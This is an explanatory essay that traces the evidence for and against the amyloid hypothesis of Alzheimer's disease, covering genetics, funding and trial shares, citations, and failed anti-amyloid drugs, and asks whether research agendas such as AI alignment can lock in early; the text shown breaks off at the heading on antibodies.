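# The Amyloid Hypothesis in Alzheimer's Research, and Whether AI Alignment Could Lock In a Favoured Agenda

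## What is the amyloid hypothesis, and why was it believed?

Alzheimer's disease is the most common form of dementia, a decline in memory and reasoning that eventually leaves people unable to look after themselves. It usually appears after the age of 65, first as forgetfulness, and goes on to affect behaviour, speech, orientation and movement. The amyloid hypothesis, often called the "amyloid cascade hypothesis", is that the disease starts when a protein fragment, amyloid-beta, accumulates in the brain and sets off the chain of events that ends in dementia. The idea took its present form in 1991 and 1992, became the field's leading explanation within the decade, and gave drug companies their main target.

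The amyloid hypothesis also has a reputation for having held on too long. *Inconsistencies and Controversies Surrounding the Amyloid Hypothesis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2014) argues that an unproven idea became so attractive that it dominated peer review and held back the alternatives. In the United States, much of that peer review takes place in study sections, panels of mostly outside scientists who score grant applications for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. If this complaint is right, the field experienced lock-in, meaning that it stayed with one approach because of earlier investment in it, even when the evidence would have favoured spreading effort. AI alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The Alzheimer's case is relevant to it because some alignment researchers suspect their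 own field of narrowing too early. John Wentworth, for example, complained in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of his colleagues work on easy problems rather than on those most likely to matter.

### Plaques and tangles

In 1907 the German psychiatrist Alois Alzheimer described the brain of Auguste Deter, who had died at 55 with dementia. Using a silver stain, he saw shrunken tissue and two kinds of deposit, plaques and tangles. Plaques are clumps, mainly of amyloid-beta, that lie between neurons. Tangles lie inside neurons and consist of tau, a protein that normally helps stabilise the cell's internal scaffolding. The same year, the Czech psychiatrist Oskar Fischer reported plaques in 12 patients.

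Neither man thought the plaques caused the disease. Alzheimer wrote only two sentences about them in his text, and *Anti-Amyloid Immunotherapies for Alzheimer's Disease* (2023) dates the idea that plaques cause the disease to the 1960s. For most of the twentieth century, physicians used the name "Alzheimer's disease" only for people who developed dementia before old age, and regarded dementia in old people as part of ageing. That changed in the 1980s, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Causes Alzheimer's?*, after a series of papers showed that the brains of the two groups looked the same. One diagnosis now covered a few hundred families with an inherited illness and tens of millions of old people without one. Much of the argument over amyloid depends on whether it was right to combine the two groups.

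### How the brain makes amyloid-beta

Enzymes cut amyloid-beta out of a longer protein, the amyloid precursor protein or APP. APP is a chain of 695 amino acids, the units from which cells build proteins, and it passes through the cell's outer membrane. If an enzyme called alpha-secretase reaches it first, the cut falls inside the amyloid-beta stretch and no amyloid-beta can form. The other route runs through two different enzymes, as *Alzheimer’s Disease: From Molecular Mechanisms to Promising Therapeutic Strategies* (2025) describes:

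1. Beta-secretase cuts APP where the amyloid-beta stretch begins. The large outer part floats away, and a stub of 99 amino acids stays in the membrane.
2. Gamma-secretase cuts the stub inside the membrane. One piece goes into the cell, and the other is an overlong amyloid-beta of 48 or 49 amino acids.
3. Gamma-secretase then trims that piece from its cut end, three or four amino acids at a time, and releases it. Most of the finished fragments have 40 amino acids, and some have 42 or 43.

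The extra two or three units matter because that end of the chain repels water. *The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease at 25 years* (Selkoe and Hardy, 2016) points out that the longer fragments stick to one another much more readily, while the 40-unit form may even work against clumping. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard and John Hardy of University College London are the hypothesis's best-known advocates, and their review is the fullest statement of the case for it.

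Healthy people make amyloid-beta all their lives, probably as a defence against microbes, so the hypothesis concerns an imbalance. A brain may produce too much amyloid-beta, too large a share of the long forms, or an unusually sticky version, or it may clear the fragment too slowly.

### The evidence, in the order it arrived

In May 1984 George Glenner and Caine Wong of the University of California, San Diego, reported isolating a protein from diseased brains in *Alzheimer's disease: initial report of the purification and characterization of a novel cerebrovascular amyloid protein* (1984). They took it from deposits in blood vessels, not from plaques, and a computer search found no similar protein among those already sequenced. Within months they reported in *Alzheimer's disease and Down's syndrome* (1984) that they had found the same protein in the brain vessels of an adult with Down syndrome.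 People with Down syndrome have three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two, so Glenner and Wong inferred that the genetic defect in Alzheimer's disease should lie on that chromosome. Other researchers confirmed the protein's presence in plaques in 1985, and in 1987 four groups independently traced the gene for amyloid precursor protein (APP) to chromosome 21.

*The history of Down syndrome–associated Alzheimer's disease; past, present, and future* (Maure‐Blesa, Carmona‐Iragui and colleagues, 2025) traces the link between the two conditions to 1929, when a doctor named Struwe found plaques in the brain of a 37-year-old with Down syndrome. Later autopsies found the full pathology of Alzheimer's disease in everyone with Down syndrome who had lived past about forty, whether or not they had shown symptoms. Loose deposits of the 42-unit fragment appear as early as age 12, before the tangles and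 damaged nerve fibres, which develop around the third decade of life.

Chromosome 21 holds many genes besides APP, but rare cases help separate APP's effect from theirs. A few people with Down syndrome have only part of the extra chromosome and lack the additional APP gene. Autopsies of two of them, who died at 72 and 78, showed no Alzheimer's pathology. Selkoe and Hardy describe the converse case, in which people have an extra copy of the APP gene without the rest of the chromosome. These people do not have Down syndrome, but they get Alzheimer's disease, typically in their mid-fifties. This is strong evidence that too much APP is enough to cause the disease. It is slightly weaker evidence about amyloid-beta, because an extra gene also produces more of the whole protein and its other fragments, and Maure‐Blesa and colleagues cite mouse experiments in which those also disturb the cell's disposal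 system.

Evidence from one family convinced most researchers. In the late 1980s Carol Jennings, a teacher in Nottingham, answered an advertisement from Hardy's laboratory, then at St Mary's Hospital Medical School in London, and reported that her father and several aunts and uncles had developed Alzheimer's disease in their mid-fifties. In November 1990 Hardy's colleague Marie-Christine Chartier-Harlin found that the affected relatives shared a mutation in the APP gene, and the group published the finding in February 1991. Each child of a carrier has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting such a mutation, and those who do will almost certainly fall ill before 65.

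Hardy soon generalised from this family to all cases of the disease. Hardy and Allsop (1991), in *Amyloid deposition as the central event in the aetiology of Alzheimer's disease*, accepted that the disease may have many causes but argued that the same pathological sequence probably follows in all cases. The next year Hardy and Gerald Higgins wrote the two-page article that gave the hypothesis its name, *Alzheimer's disease: the amyloid cascade hypothesis* (1992). They proposed that deposits of amyloid-beta are "the causative agent of Alzheimer's pathology", and that the tangles, cell loss, blood vessel damage and dementia all follow directly from them. Hardy told Quanta Magazine that he typed it over a long weekend and that *Science* accepted it unchanged. He described the reasoning as a guess that if amyloid causes the disease in this family, "maybe amyloid is the cause in all cases". Researchers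 have since cited the article more than 10,000 times, probably in part because it is so short. Hardy later remarked that even a venture capitalist could read it to the end, according to *The rare and the common*, a history of drug development for the disease.

More mutations came in, and they fitted. Yassine (2026), in *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*, an essay by an Alzheimer's researcher who has doubts about how the field used these discoveries, gives a clear account of what each one does:

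| Mutation | Gene | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | APP | Beta-secretase cuts APP more readily, so the brain makes more amyloid-beta |
| London | APP | A larger share of the amyloid-beta is of the long forms |
| Arctic | APP | The amyloid-beta molecule itself clumps more easily |
| Many presenilin mutations | PSEN1, PSEN2 | Gamma-secretase trims amyloid-beta poorly and leaves longer fragments |

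The presenilin genes were the most impressive addition to the evidence. Geneticists found them in 1995 by studying families with early disease and no APP mutation, before anyone knew what the proteins did. Presenilin later proved to be the cutting part of gamma-secretase. So without assuming anything about amyloid, geneticists had arrived at the enzyme that makes it. The linchpin of the case, according to Selkoe and Hardy, is that every dominant mutation known to cause early Alzheimer's disease lies either in the protein that gamma-secretase cuts or in the enzyme itself.

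None of this evidence addressed the common form of the disease, which begins in old age. The main support there came from APOE4, a variant of a gene for a cholesterol-carrying protein. In 1993 geneticists identified it as the major genetic risk factor for late-onset disease, and Selkoe and Hardy estimated that it contributes to more than 40 per cent of cases. Mice with different human versions of the gene clear amyloid-beta at different rates, and APOE4 impairs clearance, so it could contribute to the common disease through amyloid too. The link is less direct, however, because the gene also appears to make the brain more susceptible to tau pathology once amyloid is present.

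In 1995 researchers gave mice a mutant human APP gene and could then study plaques as they formed in a living animal. These models became widely used, but the mice had to produce far more APP than is natural, and they developed neither tangles nor much loss of neurons. In 2001 a group crossed APP mice with mice that had a mutant human tau gene and found more tau pathology in the offspring, as one would expect if amyloid acts upstream of tau. Human genetics also supports this order, since APP mutations lead to tangles of normal tau, whereas tau mutations cause a different dementia without amyloid deposits. The mice are weak evidence, however, about what starts the human disease. *On the Inadequacy of the Current Transgenic Animal Models of Alzheimer’s Disease* points out at length that their designers built them on the hypothesis. Researchers can use an animal engineered to overproduce amyloid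 to learn what amyloid does, but not whether it makes ordinary patients ill.

The last major piece of evidence was a mutation that protects against Alzheimer's instead of causing it. *A mutation in APP protects against Alzheimer's disease and age-related cognitive decline* (Jonsson, Atwal and colleagues, 2012) reported that a rare APP mutation, A673T, makes beta-secretase cut APP less, and that the amyloid-beta carriers do make clumps less. Its frequency was 0.13 per cent among Icelandic patients, 0.45 per cent in the general population and 0.79 per cent among old people with intact cognition. The hypothesis predicts that a mutation that lowers amyloid-beta for life will protect against the disease, and this one protects against the common, late form, which the family studies did not cover.

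The evidence that the APP mutation A673T protects against Alzheimer's comes from small numbers of carriers. *Rarity of the Alzheimer disease-protective APP A673T variant in the United States* (Wang, Naj and colleagues, 2015) reports one carrier among 8,943 American patients and two among 10,480 people without dementia, too few to confirm or refute a protective effect. A Finnish autopsy study found a single carrier, who had lived to almost 105 with virtually no amyloid in the brain tissue, which is consistent with protection but is only one case.

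### The early contrary evidence

Two observations were hard to reconcile with the hypothesis from the start, because if amyloid does the damage, more of it should cause more damage. Pathologists kept finding plaques, sometimes many, in the brains of people who had died without noticeable dementia. Among people with the disease, the amount of plaque corresponded poorly to how impaired they had been, whereas the number of tangles corresponded much better.

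Selkoe and Hardy argue that amyloid comes very early and sets off changes that harm neurons more directly, so nobody should expect it to track symptoms. They also argue that doctors had often not rigorously tested the people who died with plaques and clear minds, that many of these people's plaques were of the loose kind that does little harm, and that plaques may trap the smaller, more toxic clusters of amyloid-beta (oligomers). The point about timing is convincing, and later brain scans support it by showing amyloid years before symptoms. But the appeal to oligomers makes the theory harder to refute. Hardy and Higgins had blamed the deposits. If the deposits are partly protective and the harm comes from something harder to measure, a mismatch between plaque and illness is no longer strong evidence against the theory.

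Other critics questioned the order of events. Reitz (2012), in *Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*, reviewed evidence that plaques and tangles may develop independently, or that both may be products of dying neurons. Some autopsy studies found tangles in brains without plaques, and most people develop some tau pathology in the memory regions by middle age. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that this pathology stays mild and local unless amyloid makes it spread.

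Yassine argues that we can know a mutation causes a disease without knowing how. APP and presenilin have other functions in the cell, and some presenilin mutations reduce the total amount of amyloid-beta. One research group has proposed that the loss of presenilin's normal function, rather than amyloid, damages neurons. Selkoe and Hardy reply that the proportion of long amyloid-beta fragments still rises, and that more than 99 per cent of patients have normal presenilin, so its loss cannot be the general mechanism. But if the rarity of these mutations limits what we can learn from them about presenilin in ordinary patients, it should also limit what we can learn about amyloid, unless separate evidence shows that the inherited and common forms of the disease share a course.

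The largest gap in the original argument is whether findings from families with inherited Alzheimer's apply to other patients. Only around 600 families worldwide have the Jennings family's form of the disease, and all dominantly inherited forms together make up about 1 per cent of cases. Yassine asks whether the field generalised too quickly from these families, given that late-onset disease involves a much wider range of genetic and biological disturbances. He writes that similar pathology need not mean a similar cause or call for the same treatment. Old people with dementia often have other brain diseases too, which makes it harder to establish a single cause. One of the stock arguments for the hypothesis, that all patients with Alzheimer's disease have amyloid deposits, is also circular, because *Primary age-related tauopathy and the amyloid cascade hypothesis* points out that the diagnostic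 criteria require plaques.

The best reply comes from David Schneider-Joseph, an engineer who works in AI safety and spent six months on the Alzheimer's literature. *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis* compares the two forms to two robberies committed in the same town, on the same day and in the same odd manner, with the culprit of one caught on camera. In both forms, amyloid appears first in the same brain networks. Tau emerges in the same region and misfolds into the same shape, one of at least eight that it takes in human disease, and the loss of neurons follows the tau. These similarities make it likely that the sequence is the same once under way, which is roughly what Hardy and Allsop claimed in 1991. They do not prove a common origin, since different causes could lead to the same sequence.

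### Three claims under one name

People who dispute the amyloid hypothesis are often disputing different things. Three claims travel under the name, and each can be true or false while the others are not:

- The initiation claim: accumulating amyloid-beta starts the disease.
- The driver claim: amyloid-beta still drives the disease once symptoms have appeared.
- The treatment claim: removing amyloid-beta helps patients.

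Advocates of the hypothesis have claimed different things at different times. In 2002, Hardy and Selkoe's *The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's disease* described amyloid accumulation as "the primary influence driving AD pathogenesis", which covers both how the disease begins and what drives it afterwards. By 2016 they were calling the imbalance between amyloid production and clearance a "very early, often initiating factor", a more careful claim that covers only how the disease begins. After a successful trial of the antibody lecanemab, Hardy and Mummery's *An anti-amyloid therapy works for Alzheimer's disease* (2023) presented the result as proof that treatment against amyloid has a clinical benefit.

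Almost all the genetic evidence is about initiation. People with the London mutation or A673T carry it from conception, so we can learn very little from them about a 72-year-old who already has two decades of plaque and widespread tau. In Schneider-Joseph's version of the hypothesis, amyloid accumulates for about 15 years without obvious symptoms and then causes tau pathology to spread. After that, tau no longer appears to need amyloid to keep spreading, though amyloid may speed it up. On this account, the initiation claim is true and the driver claim is mostly false. If so, removing the deposits about 15 years before symptoms would prevent nearly all of the illness, but removing them after symptoms appear would achieve little.

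A failed trial in people with dementia is therefore evidence against the driver claim but little evidence against the initiation claim. A drug that slows decline slightly would show that amyloid contributes to the illness at that stage, but not that it came first. The treatment claim also depends on factors unrelated to the cause of the disease, like whether a drug reaches the brain, clears enough amyloid and does less harm than good. These distinctions are biologically reasonable, but they make the initiation claim very hard to refute in humans except by treating healthy people and waiting for years.

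### How a trial tests a treatment

Drug developers test a treatment in three phases. In phase 1, they give it to a small number of people to look for harm and find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 enrols more people, often a few hundred, to choose a dose and look for signs of benefit. Phase 3 enrols many hundreds or thousands and is meant to establish whether the drug works; regulators normally base approval on it. In a placebo-controlled trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive either the drug or an inert substitute, and usually neither patients nor doctors know who received which. The control group is important in Alzheimer's disease because patients decline at very different speeds and hopeful relatives help to report how they are doing.

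Many of these trials measure decline on the CDR-SB (Clinical Dementia Rating, Sum of Boxes). A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then scores six areas, such as memory, judgment and personal care, from 0 to 3. The total runs from 0 to 18, with higher scores meaning greater impairment. Schneider-Joseph estimates that participants in the recent antibody trials started at about 3 points, and that those on placebo worsened by about 1.5 points over 18 months. A drug that halted the disease could therefore have shown a difference of only about 1.5 points.

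Because decline is slow and expensive to measure, developers would like a quicker measure. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a regulator accepts in place of the outcome that patients care about. For anti-amyloid drugs, the obvious candidate is the amount of plaque on a PET scan, which uses a radioactive tracer that binds to amyloid. The US Food and Drug Administration relied on that measure when it approved the antibody aducanumab in June 2021, although the drug's two phase 3 trials had given conflicting evidence of clinical benefit (Lalli, Schott and colleagues, 2021, *Aducanumab*). Plaque is a sound surrogate only if the treatment claim is true, and in 2021 no trial had yet settled whether it was.

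## How much of Alzheimer's research did it occupy?

Estimates of how much Alzheimer's research relied on the amyloid hypothesis run from less than 14 per cent to 90 per cent. The 90 per cent estimate comes from Raymond Tesi, chief executive of INmune Bio, a company with an anti-inflammatory drug for the disease. The estimate of less than 14 per cent comes from the Alzheimer's Association, a US charity, in *Contrary to Clear, Verifiable Facts, Secretary Kennedy Continues to Repeat Harmful Myths*. The charity was replying to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who told Congress in 2025 that the government had spent 20 years directing research "to one hypothesis". *Blots on a field?* (2022), Charles Piller's investigation in the journal *Science*, gives a figure for government grants. Guth (2026) counts clinical trials in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern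 medicine*.

| Source | Amyloid's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Tesi | 90% | Spending by NIH, companies and foundations in 2015 that assumed removing amyloid would work |
| Piller | About half | NIH Alzheimer's money going to projects that mention amyloid |
| Guth | 30.8% | Phase 2 and 3 trials that ended between January 2010 and May 2026 |
| Guth | 11 of 12 | The largest of those trials |
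| Alzheimer's Association | Under 14% | New NIH Alzheimer's projects, 2014–2023, with amyloid-beta as the therapeutic target |

Each of these figures is a share of something different, so they conflict less than they seem to. Tesi's is the weakest. He offered it as an estimate, without a calculation, and he had spent years trying to raise money for a competing approach. It also fits poorly with the number of amyloid drugs being tested. Researchers at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, who publish a yearly census of Alzheimer's drugs, report that a third of the drugs in development in 2016 targeted amyloid (UNLV, 2026). For Tesi to be right, that third would have to have received nearly all the money. His figure is plausible for the biggest company trials but almost certainly too high for the field as a whole.

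### Government grants

NIH sorts Alzheimer's grants using the Common Alzheimer's Disease Research Ontology (CADRO), which its National Institute on Aging developed with the Alzheimer's Association. *Research and Funding* lists the seven main categories: the molecular causes of the disease, diagnosis and monitoring, the development and testing of treatments, epidemiology, care and its economics, research resources, and partnerships. None is specifically for amyloid. A laboratory study of how amyloid-beta damages neurons would fall under molecular causes, while a trial of an antibody against it would fall under treatments, so anyone estimating amyloid's share has to decide which grants to count.

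The Alzheimer's Association counted only projects with amyloid-beta as the therapeutic target. That probably leaves out most of the basic research on amyloid, where the hypothesis would have shaped what scientists thought worth studying. The charity also does not say whether its total includes work on caregiving or epidemiology, which could not have had a drug target. Piller's figure overcounts, because a grant that mentions amyloid may use an amyloid scan only to select participants, or may test a rival idea. The share of NIH work that depended on the hypothesis was therefore probably between 14 and 50 per cent, and neither source supports a narrower range.

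The period also matters, because NIH's Alzheimer's budget has grown so much. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* puts spending on Alzheimer's and other dementias at $530 million in 2008 and $2,398 million in 2019, a rise of 352 per cent after inflation. By February 2026 it exceeded $3.8 billion a year, according to the Alzheimer's Association (2026). Since 2016 NIH has also published a yearly estimate of how much more it needs for dementia research, which Congress demanded, according to ASPE, the US health department's planning office. The estimate for 2027 is $187 million, and the Alzheimer's Association says it is lobbying for that increase in *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026).

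The charity's figure of less than 14 per cent covers ten years in which funding was growing fast and study sections could afford to back more ideas. It is a fair answer to Kennedy's claim about the recent past, but it doesn't address critics' complaints about the 1990s and 2000s, when there was far less money to share out. Even 14 per cent of a $3.8 billion budget is about $530 million, as much as NIH spent on all Alzheimer's and dementia research in 2008.

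### Clinical trials

Companies pay for most trials, so grants are a poor guide to which drugs reach patients. Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014), in *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline*, found that drug companies sponsored 78 per cent of the 413 Alzheimer's trials they identified between 2002 and 2012. NIH could have funded many approaches while industry concentrated on one target.

Guth searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, for phase 2 and phase 3 trials that had finished or stopped between January 2010 and 4 May 2026. The trials had to involve people with Alzheimer's disease or milder impairment attributed to it. He excluded 70 of the 567 results, including duplicates, trials of dietary supplements and trials whose mechanism he could not determine, and sorted the remaining 497 by CADRO's list of biological targets. Amyloid was the most common target,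 with 153 trials. Neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between neurons, were second with 93, and the drugs that act on them aim only to relieve symptoms. Tau was the target in 23 trials and inflammation in 22.

The 30.8 per cent is best treated as approximate. It comes from an opinion piece by one author, which mentions no second person checking how he classified the trials. Guth put a further 118 trials in a category for "other" or unclassified mechanisms. This category mixes stem cells and lifestyle programmes with company code names that he could not match to a mechanism, although he says he had excluded trials of unknown mechanism. Amyloid's share also depends heavily on the denominator. It rises to 40 per cent without the "other" category, and to 53 per cent if we also remove the neurotransmitter drugs, on the ground that they never aimed to change the course of the disease.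 The last figure is probably too high, since some of the "other" trials tested real alternatives, but it is closer to what critics mean when they say that the search for a treatment centred on amyloid.

His more striking result, that 11 of the 12 largest trials targeted amyloid, needs a correction. Guth presents these as the largest trials in his data, with at least 1,300 participants each, but in his table's heading he calls them the largest *terminated* trials, meaning those that sponsors stopped. Large trials that ran to completion are missing. Elsewhere he discusses two trials of semaglutide, a diabetes drug that does not target amyloid, with 3,808 participants between them. At least one must have enrolled 1,904 or more, which would put it among the top seven. Three of the 12 entries are extensions of earlier trials, and extensions usually re-enrol the same patients. Even so, eight of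 the nine remaining trials tested amyloid drugs, on more than 15,000 people, and no other target had a comparable number of very large trials.

Amyloid's share of trials can be very different from its share of patients or money. Suppose that ten trials finish in one year, three of them on amyloid. One of those three is a phase 3 trial with 2,000 patients, and the other nine trials have 200 patients each. The amyloid trials cost $50,000 per patient, because of the infusions and brain scans, and the others cost $25,000. The numbers are invented, but the sizes are realistic.

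| Measure | Amyloid | Everything else | Amyloid's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| Patients | 2,400 | 1,400 | 63% |
| Cost | $120 million | $35 million | 77% |

One can truthfully say both that 70 per cent of this research went beyond amyloid and that amyloid received more than three-quarters of the money.

Guth gives enrolment figures for too few trials to calculate amyloid's true share of patients, but we can estimate it roughly. If we use the actual sizes of his 12 trials and the two semaglutide trials, and assume that all the others had 200 patients each, amyloid accounts for about 39 per cent of patients, compared with 31 per cent of trials. The true share would be higher if the remaining amyloid trials were also larger than average. No share in his data is close to 90 per cent, though the data do not include costs.

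Guth also finds that at least one rival explanation had been published by the time each of the 12 trials began. He takes this as evidence that companies ignored alternatives, but that test is very easy to meet. For example, the solanezumab extension started in December 2010, nine months after a laboratory study found that amyloid-beta can act against microbes. That finding raised a good question about what amyloid is for, but it did not give companies another drug to test. To show that money was badly allocated, Guth would need to show that some of the alternatives were ready for large trials and looked at least as promising.

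### The drugs in trials today

UNLV's yearly census, led by the neurologist Jeffrey Cummings, uses the same registry as Guth but counts trials in progress instead of finished ones. *Alzheimer's disease drug development pipeline* (Cummings, Lee and colleagues, 2019) lists 132 drugs in trials. The 2025 edition (Cummings, 2025) lists 138 drugs in 182 trials, and the 2026 edition lists 158 drugs in 192 trials as of 1 January. The *World Alzheimer Report 2026*, from a global federation of dementia associations, gives the same totals as the 2026 census, according to *Alzheimer's Is No Longer an Untreatable Disease, Major Report Concludes. Here's Why* (Cassella, 2026). Because the totals match exactly, the federation very likely took them from the census, so they are not independent confirmation.

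*Current Clinical Trials of Alzheimer's Drugs* (2026) classifies the drugs in trials in 2026 by target. Neurotransmitter receptors account for 24 per cent, inflammation and immune processes for 18 per cent, amyloid for 16 per cent and tau for 9 per cent. The rest target many other processes. Companies now sponsor 59 per cent of the trials.

Other summaries of the same census give different shares. UNLV puts amyloid at 18 per cent. The Alzheimer's Association says that over ten years amyloid has fallen from 33 per cent to about 20, while tau and inflammation have each risen from 6 per cent to about 20. Its tau figure stands out because it is more than twice the 9 per cent in the detailed breakdown. The Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation (ADDF, 2026) says that 75 per cent of current trials target something other than amyloid or tau, which is consistent with the breakdown's 16 per cent for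 amyloid and 9 per cent for tau, but not with the Association's figures of about 20 per cent for each.

The choice of denominator probably explains part of the disagreement, as it did in an earlier edition. *Tau and neuroinflammation in Alzheimer's disease* reports that 20 of the drugs in trials in January 2022, or 16.8 per cent, targeted amyloid. That percentage is their share of the 119 drugs intended to change the course of the disease. They made up 14 per cent of all 143 drugs in trials.

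A different data source can change the result much more. *A Review of the Recent Advances in Alzheimer's Disease Research* used a commercial database in the same year and found 273 drugs in active development. It lists 24.9 per cent of them under the precursor of the 42-unit form of amyloid-beta and 18.7 per cent under APP. These shares would add up to almost 44 per cent, but the two labels describe the same protein and some drugs may appear under both. The total of 273 drugs is nearly twice the census figure, so the database presumably includes many drugs not yet tested in people.

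Amyloid's share of the drugs in trials has fallen mostly because researchers are testing many more drugs of other kinds. ADDF puts the number of drugs in trials in 2016 at 93. A third of those, or 31, would have been amyloid drugs, about the same as the 25 to 32 today (16 to 20 per cent of 158). The Alzheimer's Association gives a slower growth rate, which implies about 117 drugs in 2016, about 39 of them against amyloid. On that estimate, the number of amyloid drugs has fallen, but growth elsewhere still explains most of the change in share.

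Late-stage trials have diversified too. The review *Alzheimer's disease* lists 32 drugs in phase 3 in 2024, of which 11 acted on neurotransmitters or their receptors, seven targeted amyloid and one targeted tau. Amyloid was still the most common target among drugs aimed at the disease process, but it was no longer the target of nearly all the largest trials, as it had been in the 2010s.

### Citations

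Citations offer some evidence of what researchers believed, or at least were willing to write, while money and trials measure what they did. Daly, Houot and colleagues (2020), in *Amyloid-β in Alzheimer's Disease*, examined 445 articles published between 1992 and 2019 that cited Hardy and Higgins's 1992 paper on the amyloid cascade. Guth reports that they found 62 per cent cited it neutrally and 35 per cent positively, which leaves about 3 per cent that cited it sceptically.

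Guth concludes that the field did not lose confidence as trials failed. The totals cannot show that, because they combine 27 years and could hide a decline in enthusiasm after 2010. A neutral citation is also often a formality that authors include in the opening paragraph because everyone does. Notably few authors used the citation to disagree, but scientists who doubted the hypothesis may have cited its critics instead, or may have thought that open disagreement would hurt them with reviewers. Either would make doubt look rarer in this sample than it was.

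Steven Greenberg, a neurologist in Boston, studied how citations can create a consensus that the data do not support. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), in the *BMJ*, traces the claim that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, patients' muscles produce amyloid-beta, which then injures them. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers on the claim in PubMed and mapped the 675 citations between them. He counted 220,553 chains of citations supporting the claim, such as a review citing a second review that cites an experiment.

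The citations led back to very little evidence. Greenberg found that authors tended to cite the experiments that supported the claim and pass over those that weakened or refuted it. Reviews and other papers without new data then multiplied the supportive citations. Some hypotheses came to be treated as fact simply because later authors cited them as fact. He also obtained NIH grant applications under the US freedom of information law and found the same distortions in them, sometimes as part of the argument for funding.

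Greenberg's study concerns a muscle disease and one narrow claim with few experiments behind it. The amyloid hypothesis of Alzheimer's has far more evidence in its favour, including the genetics, so his result does not imply that its reputation is equally unfounded. It does show that a large number of supportive citations is weak evidence that a claim is true, and that reviewers who rely on the published consensus can end up funding work on that basis. To find out whether this happened with Alzheimer's, someone would have to identify the experiments that went against the main claims about amyloid and check how often later papers left them out, as Greenberg did for the muscle claim.

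## Why did failed drug trials not displace it?

Between 2000 and 2023, companies tested many drugs against amyloid-beta, and nearly all failed to help patients. Advocates of the amyloid hypothesis usually had an explanation: the drug came too late, removed too little amyloid, attacked the wrong form of it, or did harm of its own. Any of these explanations could be true of a particular trial. To judge whether the field was right to accept them, we need to know which ones later trials tested and what the results were.

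### A vaccine that cleared plaques

The first attempt was AN1792, a vaccine made from the 42-unit form of amyloid-beta. Its developer, Elan, hoped that patients would make antibodies against the fragment and clear it, as mice had done. A first trial of 80 patients began in 2000. Elan and its partner Wyeth stopped injections in a second trial, of 372 patients, in January 2002 because some people had developed brain inflammation. *Anti-Aβ Antibodies and Cerebral Amyloid Angiopathy Complications* puts the number at 18 of the 300 who received the vaccine. Nobody had received more than three of the six planned doses, and only 59 people had reached the intended antibody level.

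Defenders could fairly say that the vaccine's toxicity had cut the test short, and the follow-up of the second trial gave them some encouragement. *Long-Term Follow-Up of Patients Immunized with AN1792* (Vellas, Black and colleagues, 2009) compared 25 of the strong antibody responders with 30 people from the placebo group after about 4.6 years. The responders had lost 25 per cent less of their ability to manage daily life. However, the two groups scored about the same on two standard cognitive tests, and fewer than half of the eligible patients took part. The comparison was also no longer randomised, and people whose immune systems respond strongly may be healthier to begin with.

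Autopsies from the first trial were more damaging. Nicoll, Buckland and colleagues (2019), in *Persistent neuropathological effects 14 years following amyloid-β immunization in Alzheimer’s disease*, examined the brains of 22 participants who died over the following 15 years. Sixteen had Alzheimer's disease and had received the vaccine. Fourteen of them showed signs of plaque removal. In five, the removal was nearly complete, yet all five had progressed to severe dementia. Tangles were widespread in their brains, although cleared areas contained less tau than areas with plaques.

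Nicoll and colleagues suggest that tau may have gone on spreading without the plaques. This "too late" explanation fits what they saw, but accepting it means giving up any strong form of the driver claim (that amyloid-beta still drives the disease once symptoms have appeared). Evidence from five brains cannot rule out a modest slowing of the disease.

### Drugs that block the enzymes

Semagacestat, from Eli Lilly, blocked gamma-secretase, the enzyme that makes the final cut in producing amyloid-beta. Lilly enrolled about 2,600 people with mild to moderate disease in two phase 3 trials. It stopped both in 2010 because patients on the drug were declining faster than those on placebo, and more of them had skin cancer. Gamma-secretase also cuts many other proteins, including Notch, which cells use to signal to one another, so defenders of the amyloid hypothesis blamed the failure on the drug's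 side effects.

Hardy has given two accounts of semagacestat's failure. Karran and Hardy (2014), in *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs*, wrote that researchers had definitively shown that the drug hit its target in humans, and that the trials had at least ruled out this line of treatment. Two years later, Selkoe and Hardy wrote that nobody had direct proof that semagacestat lowered amyloid-beta in humans, and that its failure should not have discouraged work on safer versions.

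There is some evidence for each account. *Fluid Biomarkers in Clinical Trials of Alzheimer's Disease Therapeutics* reports that single doses sharply cut amyloid-beta production in healthy volunteers. *Peripheral and central effects of γ-secretase inhibition by semagacestat in Alzheimer's disease* found that amyloid-beta levels in the phase 3 patients fell in the blood but did not change in the spinal fluid, possibly because doctors took few samples and took them at the wrong times. It is uncertain which account is right, but the second is convenient for the hypothesis and understates the volunteer data.

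BACE inhibitors offered a way to test the explanation. They block a different enzyme, beta-secretase, which makes the first cut, and so should lower amyloid-beta without semagacestat's side effects. By October 2016 companies had started five very large trials of three such drugs, verubecestat, lanabecestat and elenbecestat, with a total of 9,817 participants by Guth's figures. Merck's verubecestat lowered amyloid-beta in the spinal fluid by more than 60 per cent, which left little doubt that it hit its target, but it did not slow the disease. *Therapeutic agents for Alzheimer’s disease* reports that BACE inhibitors made cognition worse and that verubecestat sped up the shrinkage of the hippocampus, a region essential for memory. The sponsors had stopped all five trials by the end of 2019.

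Treating people earlier did not help either. Novartis and its partners gave another BACE inhibitor, umibecestat, to people at high genetic risk who had no symptoms, and stopped the trials in 2019 when those taking it did slightly worse on cognitive tests. The worsening came early and eased after people stopped the drug, which suggests it disturbed normal brain function rather than speeding up the disease. Selkoe and Hardy had warned in 2016 that beta-secretase cuts many other proteins and that side effects might appear, so this explanation predates the results. These trials are strong evidence against lowering amyloid-beta production this way, but weaker evidence about what starts the disease.

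### The first antibodies

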